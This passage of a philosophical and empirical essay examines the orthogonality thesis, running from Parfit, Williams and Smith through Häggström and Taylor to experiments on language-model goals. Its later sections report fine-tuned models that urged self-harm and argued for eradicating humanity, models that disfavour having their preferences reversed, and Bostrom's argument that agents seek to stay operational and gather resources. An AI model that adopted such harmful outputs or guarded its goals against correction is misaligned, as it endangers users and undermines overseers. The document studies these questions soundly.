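Chappell objects that Indy does not really care about Tuesdays, because his preference follows a change in how pain feels. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. Chappell therefore proposes a purer test. Indy must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, when a machine will make him believe that it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself. If he chooses Wednesday, he was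 never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he no longer seems reasonable.

This shows that Indy is a poor example of the attitude Parfit had in mind. But someone who chooses the Tuesday suffering still has no false beliefs or conflicting preferences, and Chappell relies on the intuition that the choice is mad. Street could admit that the choice looks mad to people who care about all their days equally, but deny that the person making it has overlooked a reason.

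Street would say this because of her general view of reasons, a version of Humean constructivism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, she thinks an agent's reasons depend on the values the agent happens to start with. She accepts that there could be an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, who values making people suffer above everything else and so has reason to torture people for fun. Street doesn't think this weakens anyone else's commitment to kindness. Nobody has to love the particular people they love, but they still find that love just as compelling. Michael Bratman objects that how strongly love drives people is a different question from whether it has authority over them.

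James Lenman, another Humean constructivist, wants to rule Caligula out. He thinks people work out what to do by deliberating with one another over time, and that no community doing this could accept torture for fun. But Caligula can refuse to take part. According to the encyclopedia, Lenman would see this as a political collapse, not a fault in Caligula's reflection. Street later looked for a way to make ethics more objective. She suggested that every agent faces the problem of becoming attached to things it can lose, and that the best solution may be to identify with awareness as such instead of with one particular life, which leads to compassion. A paperclip maximizer also faces the possibility of loss, but it could respond by protecting its paperclips better, without becoming compassionate.

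### Coherence and responding to reasons

Parfit and Street can agree about all of the man's attitudes and still disagree about whether he is irrational. Worsnip, in *Immorality and Irrationality*, distinguishes two meanings of "irrational" that help explain why. Structural rationality is coherence among a person's attitudes, such as having consistent beliefs and intending the means to one's ends. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons one has. Someone who believes that the earth is flat, and that every scientist who denies it belongs to a conspiracy, may have perfectly coherent beliefs, but he is substantively irrational because his evidence shows that he is wrong.

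Parfit's man is structurally rational, but Parfit thinks he is substantively irrational because he ignores the reason that the coming agony gives him. Street thinks he has no such reason unless it follows from something he values. They disagree about whether any reasons exist independently of what a person cares about, and testing the man's consistency could not settle that.

Worsnip thinks that serious immorality is substantively irrational but need not be structurally irrational. He makes an exception for people whose ignorance is not their fault, since a diner who cannot know that the fish contains salmonella is not irrational to eat it. This view lets him answer Philippa Foot, who argued in 1972 that moral rules have no more claim than rules of etiquette to give everyone a reason to obey them. She said that a man who rejects morality is guilty of "villainy but not of inconsistency", and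 that he need not be irrational, because irrational people defeat their own purposes. Worsnip replies that she has shown only that the villain is coherent. If moral rules give everyone reasons, the villain fails to respond to those reasons, and he can do so without defeating any purpose of his own.

Benjamin Kiesewetter tries to show that Parfit's man is irrational without implying that most villains are too. He counts an attitude as irrational only if there are no possible circumstances in which the person's reasons would support it. He thinks Future-Tuesday Indifference meets this condition but an intention to eat meat does not, even if eating meat is wrong, because in some possible world eating meat harms no animal. Worsnip objects that by this test the flat-earther is not irrational either, since someone in a very different world could have good evidence that the earth was flat. The same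 would be true of someone who intends to start a nuclear war, because in some possible world the war would do more good than harm.

Some philosophers make the bolder claim that immoral action is always incoherent. Julia Markovits argues for this in *Moral Reason*, and Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, tries to identify the steps of her argument that a subjectivist can reject. Markovits's view threatens the separability claim more than Parfit's does, or Worsnip's, which allows for a completely coherent villain. A planner with conflicting intentions will often undermine its own plans, so if bad ends always brought incoherence, they might make an agent less capable.

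Bostrom's "intelligence" requires more than structural rationality, though. The flat-earther is coherent but would plan a voyage badly, because a good planner must also respond well to evidence, which is part of substantive rationality. Worsnip sees no justification for requiring people to respond to evidence and to reasons of self-interest while excusing them from moral reasons. He may be right about what makes someone irrational. But evidence and moral reasons differ in how they affect what an agent can do. A navigator who ignores the evidence about the earth's shape will miss the port, but ignoring his crew's suffering need not stop him from reaching it and may even get him there sooner.

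### Williams on reasons and present motives

Bernard Williams gave the most influential argument that reasons depend on an agent's motives. In "Internal and External Reasons" he claimed that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead to it from the motives the person already has. Deliberation in his sense includes finding means to an end, correcting false beliefs, imagining what an outcome would be like, and working out what would satisfy a vague desire. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix tonic with petrol, which he believes is gin. He thinks he has a reason to drink the mixture, but on Williams's view he does not, because his desire for gin would not lead him to drink it if he knew what was in the bottle.

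Williams's test case comes from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because his forefathers were all soldiers. Owen has no wish to join and hates everything about military life. If sound deliberation from his actual motives would not lead him to want to join, Williams thinks he has no reason to enlist. The family would then be claiming that Owen has an external reason, one that doesn't depend on his motives, and Williams denies that such reasons exist.

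His main argument, as Worsnip reconstructs it, starts from the idea that a person's reasons must be able to explain what the person does:

1. If Owen has a reason to enlist, that reason could explain his enlisting.
2. An external reason could explain it only if Owen came to believe that he had the reason, and in believing this he would be seeing the matter correctly.
3. So if Owen has an external reason, rational deliberation would lead him to want to enlist, whatever he wanted before.
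4. But rational deliberation can produce a new motive only from an existing one.
5. So Owen has no external reason.

Worsnip argues that the phrase "rational deliberation" changes meaning during the argument. If it means making one's attitudes coherent, a believer in external reasons should reject the third step, because Owen could be coherent and still miss a reason. If it means responding to all one's reasons, she should reject the fourth step, because she thinks that recognizing a reason can produce a motive on its own. Williams could insist that this is psychologically impossible. Worsnip replies that Williams's opponents deny this, and that the result is at best a standoff.

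Williams also thought that people who call a cruel man irrational are bluffing, when they could just call him cruel. Worsnip uses an example to explain why this remark is attractive. Ben wants very much to avoid doing wrong. He knows that eating meat contributes to animal suffering, but he eats it because he thinks such suffering matters little. Suppose he is mistaken and ought to know better. In one sense, Ben is still not irrational, and neither is a man who cares nothing for morality. This can't be because Ben lacks a reason to stop eating meat, since his desire to avoid wrongdoing gives him one. Worsnip's explanation is that both men are coherent.

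The argument about reasons matters less to the separability claim than either side might expect, because Williams and Worsnip can both accept that a machine that wants only paperclips is possible. On Williams's view, the machine has no reason to spare anyone unless sparing them leads to more paperclips, while on Worsnip's view it has a reason and ignores it.

### Smith's claim that rational agents would converge

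In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith accepted that people's reasons depend on what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, but he thought everyone would then want the same things. On his account, full rationality requires true beliefs and careful imagination, as Williams said, and also desires that fit together as a unified whole.

Suppose a woman wants to help a neighbour, a sick colleague, and a stranger who has missed the last bus. She may see that a general concern for people in trouble would make sense of all three desires, and so acquire that concern. Smith compared this with the way people adjust their beliefs about particular cases and general principles until the beliefs fit together. He thought that all fully rational agents who revised their desires in this way would arrive at the same ones. People who argue about what there is reason to do take themselves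 to be discussing a single question, and moral arguments often produce agreement, which Smith took as some evidence for convergence.

Smith discussed a successful criminal who sincerely thinks he has reason to get rich however much it harms other people. Smith accused this man of intellectual arrogance, because he sticks to his opinion although almost everyone disagrees. The criminal could answer that he does not disagree with them about anything, since they have reason to protect their money and he has reason to take it.

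If coherence alone made agents' desires converge, the separability claim would face a serious problem, because capable planners need a good deal of coherence. But people who argue with one another already share many concerns, so their agreement is weak evidence about minds that share none. A machine with only one ultimate desire also has nothing to unify. The woman's three desires led her to a general concern for people in trouble, but a desire for paperclips doesn't lead to any similar concern. Smith has since given up his account of how desires can be rationally criticized, on which the convergence claim depended.

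### From moral knowledge to action

Even if ultimate ends can be irrational, something has to make an intelligent agent give up the bad ones. Häggström considers a machine that cares only about winning at Go. It could easily work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments or reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering. He expects it to answer "Yes, but so what". Häggström argues that moral knowledge would stop every such machine only if there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and learning it compels the agent to act accordingly. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order.

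| Condition that fails | What a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer might do |
|---|---|
| There is an objectively true morality | Learn everything people believe about right and wrong, with no further moral truth to discover |
| Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it | Make paperclips without ever finding out that this is wrong |
| Any such agent that learns it acts on it | Find out that it ought to stop, and carry on |
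| None of them | Stop making paperclips, unless morality happens to favour them |

The whole combination cannot be more probable than its least likely part. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.7 to moral realism, 0.5 to the claim about learning given realism, and 0.4 to the claim about action given both. The probability of all three is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14. Häggström is sceptical of the combination but thinks nobody should give it a probability of exactly zero or one.

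Other possibilities lie between the Tall Order and the orthogonality thesis. Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström pictures an agent's final goal as a point that moves as the agent revises it. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, while the Tall Order implies that every sufficiently intelligent agent's goal ends up in the same place. There might instead be a limited number of resting places, some much better for humans than others, and the one an agent reached would depend on its starting goal.

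The Tall Order would not necessarily keep people safe, either. Häggström cites Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* on what would follow if the true morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, which tells everyone to produce as much pleasure as possible. A machine that obeyed it would have reason to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and give up the other galaxies.

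### The amoralist

The condition about action resembles motivational internalism, which rules out amoralists, people who make sincere moral judgements and are unmoved by them. Suppose a magistrate gives her friends excellent moral advice, notices things they have missed, and changes her mind when she hears a good argument. But she herself does whatever suits her and feels no pull towards what she judges to be right. If such a person could exist, internalism is false.

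R. M. Hare suggested that such people use moral words in inverted commas, so that by "wrong" they mean only what other people call wrong. This fits someone who repeats conventional opinions, but the magistrate sometimes concludes that nearly everyone is mistaken about a moral question. She cannot mean that nearly everyone is mistaken about what nearly everyone calls wrong. Smith offered a better comparison, with a person blind from birth who uses a device to name colours correctly. Many people doubt that he fully understands "red", so using a word correctly may not be enough for having the concept. An externalist can reply that the blind person lacks an experience of red, whereas the magistrate lacks only a motive, and the dispute is about whether that motive is part of understanding "wrong".

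If internalism is true by definition, that does little to make a clever machine safe. Internalists would say that a machine with all the magistrate's skill and none of the motivation does not really judge that killing people is wrong. This moves the machine up one row in the table, from failing to act on the moral truth to failing to learn it, but it still goes on making paperclips.

Smith himself defended a weaker internalism, according to which someone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. On this view amoralists can exist, but they are irrational. His main argument is that a good person's motives reliably follow changes in her moral judgment. If she decides after a long argument that she should vote for a different party, she normally comes to want to vote for it. Externalists can explain this by a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith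 thought that a person who cared about honesty and her friends' welfare only because of that desire would have a fetish for morality. Yet the desire often seems admirable. Someone unsure whether to tell a dying friend an unwelcome truth may want above all to do the right thing, before she knows what it is. An agent without that desire, or any other concern that could connect its moral opinions to its motives, might change those opinions and keep its aims.

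In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, most philosophers favoured moral realism, but they split almost evenly on internalism. The results do not show how many accept both realism and internalism. Someone who accepts both can still reject Häggström's condition about action, since internalists allow that a stronger desire can defeat a moral motive.

### Whether a good planner would have to learn the moral truth

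Some critics of Bostrom think that self-motivating moral truths, if there were any, would rule out many of the goals he allows. They argue that a machine whose plans would harm people must expect resistance, so it needs to predict what people will do. What people do depends partly on moral truths, so predicting it well requires learning those truths. Since the truths motivate whoever knows them, the machine will drop its harmful plans. The critics admit exceptions, such as a machine whose activities nobody notices until it is too late, or one too powerful for human resistance to matter.

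The argument seems weakest in its claim that prediction requires knowing moral truths. An anthropologist who wants to predict what villagers will do about a suspected witch needs to know what they believe about witches, and there are no truths about witches for her to learn. Similarly, a machine might need to know only what people think is right. The critics can reasonably reply that someone who wants to predict what a class will write when a teacher asks for 68 plus 57 does best to work out the sum. If people gradually discover moral truths as they discover truths of arithmetic, a machine that wants to predict their future opinions may have to work out the same truths. Or it could infer those truths from the opinions it expects careful people to reach.

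A related argument appeals to general reasoning ability. Natural selection favoured humans who survived and had children, yet the reasoning ability it produced lets people prove theorems about infinite sets, which were no use to their ancestors. On this view, the same ability lets people see that pain on a Tuesday is as bad as pain on a Wednesday. A machine capable of taking over the world would need to know calculus and recognize that nobody can be a married bachelor. If it can discover such truths, which no one can see or touch, it would be odd if it could not discover moral truths too. A machine that failed to discover them is conceivable but unlikely, like a brilliant biologist who rejects evolution.

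This makes it more likely that an intelligent machine would learn moral truths if they exist. The comparison with mathematics is imperfect, because false mathematics tends to lead to contradictions or practical failures, such as collapsed bridges. A false moral outlook may be as coherent as the true one, and acting on it need not cause a planner's plans to fail. The argument also concerns what to expect of most intelligent machines, while the orthogonality thesis allows for unusual ones.

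The man in Parfit's example of Future-Tuesday Indifference prefers to have his operation on a Tuesday, even though he knows how much it will hurt, that Tuesday is an arbitrary name, and that the day of the week makes no difference to his pain. This makes the example awkward for these critics, because some of them reason that he would see that the day makes no difference if he were more intelligent. If Parfit is right that the preference is irrational, and if such a man is possible, then his knowledge does not correct his irrational end.

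### Bostrom's missing faculty

These critics still have to meet the suggestion by Bostrom that a perfect planner might lack the faculty needed to comprehend self-motivating moral truths.

How plausible this is depends on how people come to know moral truths. If they do so partly by feeling sympathy or guilt, a planner might lack that faculty as easily as a physicist might be tone-deaf. If they use only the general ability to recognize reasons, it is less clear what a planner could lack, since a good planner must recognize reasons for belief. Errol Lord's account of rationality suggests an answer. On his account, having a reason, in the sense that matters for rationality, requires knowing how to use it as a reason, which requires some disposition to act on it. An agent could know how to treat a barometer reading as a reason to expect rain without knowing how to treat a child's distress as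 a reason to help.

Lord concludes that the amoralist is not irrational. Worsnip objects that by the same standard the flat-earther would not be irrational either, since he isn't disposed to trust scientists. The objection is strong, but it leaves open the possibility that someone lacks such a disposition, and Worsnip himself says that people who lack it seem rationally worse off than those who have it and fail to use it.

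A missing faculty makes an agent bad at some goals. Parfit's man would be very bad at minimizing pain over his whole life, because he would keep moving his pains to Tuesdays even when that made them worse. A machine that could not comprehend moral truths would likewise be bad at always doing what is right. This is no problem for Bostrom's view, because a machine with the faculty could have the goal of always doing what is right, and one without it could have the goal of making paperclips.

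The hardest case for him is a machine whose final goal is to do as much wrong as possible because it is wrong. To choose the worst acts, it seems to need a full understanding of morality. But if full understanding always produced an overriding motive to do right, gaining it would make the machine abandon its goal. The machine might avoid this by relying on other people's judgement, as a colour-blind decorator can ask a friend which paints clash. It could ask a conscientious person which acts are worst and believe the answers without fully understanding why they are true.

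## What the claim says about systems that are trained

Even if a machine could have the final goal of doing wrong, that doesn't mean anyone is likely to build such a machine. People who worry about AI mostly want to know what goals the machines that companies train will actually have.

Bostrom leaves open how hard it would be to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, even for people who knew how to make it intelligent. Armstrong adds that a specific team will build the first AIs with specific methods, which will probably aim at a narrow range of goals. He concludes that the relevance of the thesis for designers is "mainly limited to a warning" that they cannot rely on intelligence to produce good goals, so they have to work on the goals directly.

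### From possible to likely

Suppose a company trains a thousand highly intelligent machines by the same method. The orthogonality thesis could be true whether all of them had paperclips as their only goal or all of them were kind, as long as equally intelligent machines with other goals were possible.

Far more possible goals are bad for people than good for them, so a machine with a randomly drawn goal would probably be dangerous. This doesn't show that a trained system is likely to be dangerous, because training doesn't draw goals at random. In the same way, most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most pages in a library make sense because people wrote them on purpose. To show that dangerous goals are likely and not just possible, the argument needs a further premise about how training selects goals.

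None of the four philosophical claims supplies that premise. The claim about motivation implies that learning facts will not by itself make a machine kind, but its trainers might make it kind in some other way, and the claim doesn't imply anything about how often they would succeed. If the claim about ends is true, neither kindness nor paperclip-making is contrary to reason, but that gives us no grounds for expecting either. The claims about inference and content concern what statements imply and mean, not how machines acquire their goals. Rejecting the claims would not settle the matter either. Even if Kant is right that some ends are contrary to reason, engineers might mostly produce excellent planners that pursue those ends.

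Evidence about a machine's goals has to come from somewhere else, and Bostrom suggests some sources. If its designers are competent, the goals they meant to give it are evidence of the goals it has. If it is a digital copy of a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives, though the copying could corrupt them. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents would pursue things that help with almost any goal, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources. The thesis predicts some of the means a machine would use, but not its final goal.

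### Taylor's objection

Engineers do not usually write a goal into a modern AI system as a separate line of code. A language model, for example, is a neural network that produces text. Its developers first adjust billions of numbers in the network until it predicts text well, then adjust them further so that it gives the kinds of answers they want. The same numbers affect both what the model can do and how it behaves.

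Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, doubts that real agents divide into a part that knows and a part that wants. If they did, an agent could become more intelligent without changing what it wants. She gives several arguments that learning tends to change both what an agent knows and what it wants.

An agent has to state its goals in the concepts it has, and those concepts change as it learns. Suppose a machine's goal is to preserve every species of fish in a lake. It then studies their genes and discovers that what it had counted as one species is three populations that sometimes interbreed. Its original goal doesn't determine whether it should preserve all three. Taylor compares this to finding that a house has more rooms than you thought, connected in a different way. There may be several ways to match the old concepts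 to the new ones, and she knows of no satisfactory rule for choosing among them. She suspects that a mind that thought mainly in terms of physics would find paperclips a less natural thing to care about.

This goes further than Putnam's point about words like "cruel", because even a goal stated in purely descriptive words may need reinterpreting. The machine at the lake might make a choice its designers did not foresee. But the argument gives no reason to think the choice would be morally better, or that a different machine would make the same one.

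Taylor also argues that intelligence affects how consistent an agent's preferences are. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink he started with. An intelligent agent has reason to avoid this, but a simple one may lack the computing power to make its preferences consistent. If so, preferences tend to change as intelligence increases, which counts against the strong claim that building an intelligent agent to pursue a goal is no harder than the goal itself requires.

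A third argument is mathematical. Decision theory explains a choice by combining probabilities with utilities, but different combinations of the two can explain the same choice. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella.

| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Utility of umbrella in rain | 8 | 4 |
| Utility of umbrella in dry weather | 4 | 4 |
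| Utility of no umbrella in rain | 2 | 1 |
| Utility of no umbrella in dry weather | 9 | 9 |
| Expected utility of taking it | 6 | 4 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 5.5 | 3.67 |

The second description doubles the weight of rain relative to dry weather and halves every utility she gets in rain. The total for each option shrinks by a third, so she takes the umbrella under either description. Taylor infers that the line between what an agent believes and what it values is partly arbitrary. Beliefs are clearly not independent of intelligence, so Taylor doubts that values are independent of it.

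She considers this argument weaker than the one about consistency, and it has a gap. If the woman sees dark clouds, the probability of rain goes up on both descriptions, and they still recommend the same choice with no change in the utilities. So the example shows there is more than one way to draw the line, but not that learning moves her values across it.

### Between independence and convergence

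Taylor calls intelligence and values "oblique". She thinks more intelligence tends to change an agent's values, but she does not expect all agents to end up with the same values, because something like a paperclip maximizer still seems possible to her. She therefore rejects both the orthogonal view, that greater intelligence would leave an agent's values unchanged, and what she calls the "diagonal" view, that agents would converge on the same final goals as they became more intelligent.

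Taylor's model for this is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which programs bet on them. Proofs settle some of the bets. For statements that can be neither proved nor disproved, the prices can end up at many different levels, but they keep adjusting to fit the other prices along the way. She thinks reflection could similarly change an agent's values without making any one outcome inevitable.

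She guesses that intelligence and values are only about three degrees away from full convergence, though she admits she does not know exactly what the number would measure. One critic guessed sixty degrees. No one has defined the angle, so the guesses show only how differently she and the critic picture the same middle position.

Taylor has since given an example closer to current training methods. Suppose engineers want a program to win the video game Minecraft. If they rewarded it only for winning, it would have little to learn from, because it would almost never win by accident. In practice they do better by also rewarding it for exploring and collecting resources. The winning program has then been trained to pursue things other than winning. With this kind of training, some goals are easier than others to combine with skill.

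A defender of orthogonality can accept most of this and keep the weaker form of the thesis, which is about which agents are possible. For any consistent goal, stated in concepts that match the world closely enough to survive further learning, some course of training or design might produce an intelligent agent with that goal. Taylor has doubts even about the weak form, because very inconsistent preferences would limit an agent's intelligence, but its defenders can treat such preferences as another exception. She also allows that some design might keep goals and intelligence separate, but thinks this tells us little about people or the machines they are likely to build.

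Another objection is that if superintelligent machines could end up with different values, only some of them good for people, it matters as much as ever which values they get. Taylor disagrees, because she thinks people have less influence over the result than they hope, and that human values could not survive the change intact. But she says explicitly that her position does not imply that intelligence will make machines good.

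### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on language models provide some evidence about how training shapes conduct. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples, all of them computer code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money quickly, and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they have since produced it in other models by training them on incorrect advice and even on apparently harmless data.

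Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen sets of training examples and compared each model's answers to 3,202 test items before and after. The items covered eight kinds of bad conduct, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans. They left out items on the same subject as the training examples, because a model trained to write unsafe code would be expected to write more of it. For twelve of the thirteen sets, they also trained a comparison model on the same prompts with good answers. These comparison models showed almost no increase in bad conduct, so the increase in the other models came from the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

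Models that misbehaved at nearly the same overall rate could still do so in very different ways. An earlier study had found that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice gave directly harmful recommendations. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once on each set, and other language models graded the answers, so some of the detailed differences may be due to chance or to the graders.

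These results give modest support to separability in principle. The researchers counted only coherent answers and measured the models' abilities separately, to avoid mistaking a confused model for a malicious one. A model that answers coherently but recommends violence is at least a small example of ability without good conduct. But a harmful answer doesn't show that a model has a harmful final goal, and the experiments don't show what a superintelligence could want.

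They tell us more about present training. An engineer who changed the destination in a route planner would not expect its other behaviour to change, but training a language model to do one bad thing can change its conduct on many other subjects. This fits Taylor's doubt that the model's parts are neatly separate. Researchers disagree about why the change spreads. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character that the model has already learned to imitate. Others think the model responds to the intentions that the examples suggest, or that the training process itself is the cause.

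Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment varied considerably between questions. Patterns of activity inside a model before fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer a given question afterwards. How a model behaves after fine-tuning therefore seems to depend on what it had already learned as well as on the new examples.

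*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about these results. It also produced misalignment with narrow training, and at first a few good examples seemed to remove it almost immediately. This turned out to be largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the lengths were matched, training could make the models misaligned and then well behaved again in repeated cycles. Behavior that changes so easily is weak evidence that a model has acquired a lasting goal.

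### Whether larger models have more coherent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders, since a model might favour whichever option came first. They then looked for cycles in the choices, like the one with tea, coffee and cocoa.

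If a model chose at random, a quarter of the groups of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. A single set of utilities also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

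This fits Taylor's claim that preferences become more consistent as intelligence increases. But more consistent preferences need not be better. For example, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o's choices implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. These choices were answers to questions about imaginary outcomes, though, and a model might not act on them when using tools or doing a long task.

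Larger models' utilities also resembled one another more closely. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this happens because developers train their models on much of the same text. If they are right, equally capable models trained on very different text might disagree. Scale also did not make the preferences permanent. When the researchers retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell even in situations that had not come up in training.

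Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed. This fits Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument that an agent has reason to keep its existing goals. However, Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) complicates the connection between scale and coherence. It divides a model's errors into bias and variance. A clock that is always ten minutes fast has bias, while one that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow has variance. In experiments on long sequences of steps, larger models had much less bias than smaller ones, but their variance fell by less.

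Suppose a small model's error consists of 8 units of bias and 2 of variance, and a large model's consists of 2 of bias and 1 of variance. The large model's total error is much smaller, 3 units instead of 10, but variance accounts for a third of it instead of a fifth. Its remaining mistakes therefore look less like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' findings, since a model can choose consistently between short descriptions and still behave erratically during a long task. Neither result shows whether a highly intelligent agent could pursue a bad goal consistently.

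### Whether people expect clever machines to be good

Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite research showing that more capable models on the market tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this mainly to safety training, in which developers reward a model for answers that people approve of and test it for harmful ones. A capable model that never had this training, or had it removed, does not show the same agreement. The orthogonality thesis allows for such a correlation between capability and moral agreement.

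Myers and Everett wanted to know whether people expect intelligence by itself to make a machine moral. They ran nine studies with a total of 3,895 participants and registered their plans in advance. Participants read about an imaginary AI called OmegaAI, and in most of the main studies other participants read about a man called Tom. In some versions, a breakthrough suddenly made OmegaAI far more intelligent, and a pill made Tom more intelligent.

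People might reasonably expect a more intelligent machine to know more about morality without expecting it to care about morality. Myers and Everett therefore asked separate questions about moral competence, such as understanding moral norms, and moral motivation, such as wanting to avoid harm. They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

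In a study of 353 people, those who read about a highly intelligent agent rated it higher for both competence and motivation. The effect was much larger for competence, where the level of intelligence explained about half of the variation that the study's other factors did not, compared with 16% for motivation. In a study of 362 people, the breakthrough raised OmegaAI's ratings for moral motivation by about 1.07 standard deviations, while the pill raised Tom's by 0.56. Participants also trusted OmegaAI more after the breakthrough, but did not trust Tom significantly more after the pill.

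In some studies participants thought greater intelligence made the machine more dangerous, in some they thought it made the machine less dangerous, and in others it made no clear difference. Myers and Everett suggest that people expect a more intelligent machine to be better able to cause harm but less inclined to do so.

The participants were mostly British, and they rated short descriptions rather than machines they had used. Their answers do not amount to rejecting the orthogonality thesis, since they were asked what to expect. Some may have assumed that developers would make OmegaAI behave well, though the story mentioned only an increase in its intelligence. Myers and Everett worry that people who credit intelligence with the results of safety training will see less need to pay for that training. Someone who trusts a safety-trained product because it is clever may be right to trust it,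 but may then mistakenly trust an equally clever model that has not had the training.
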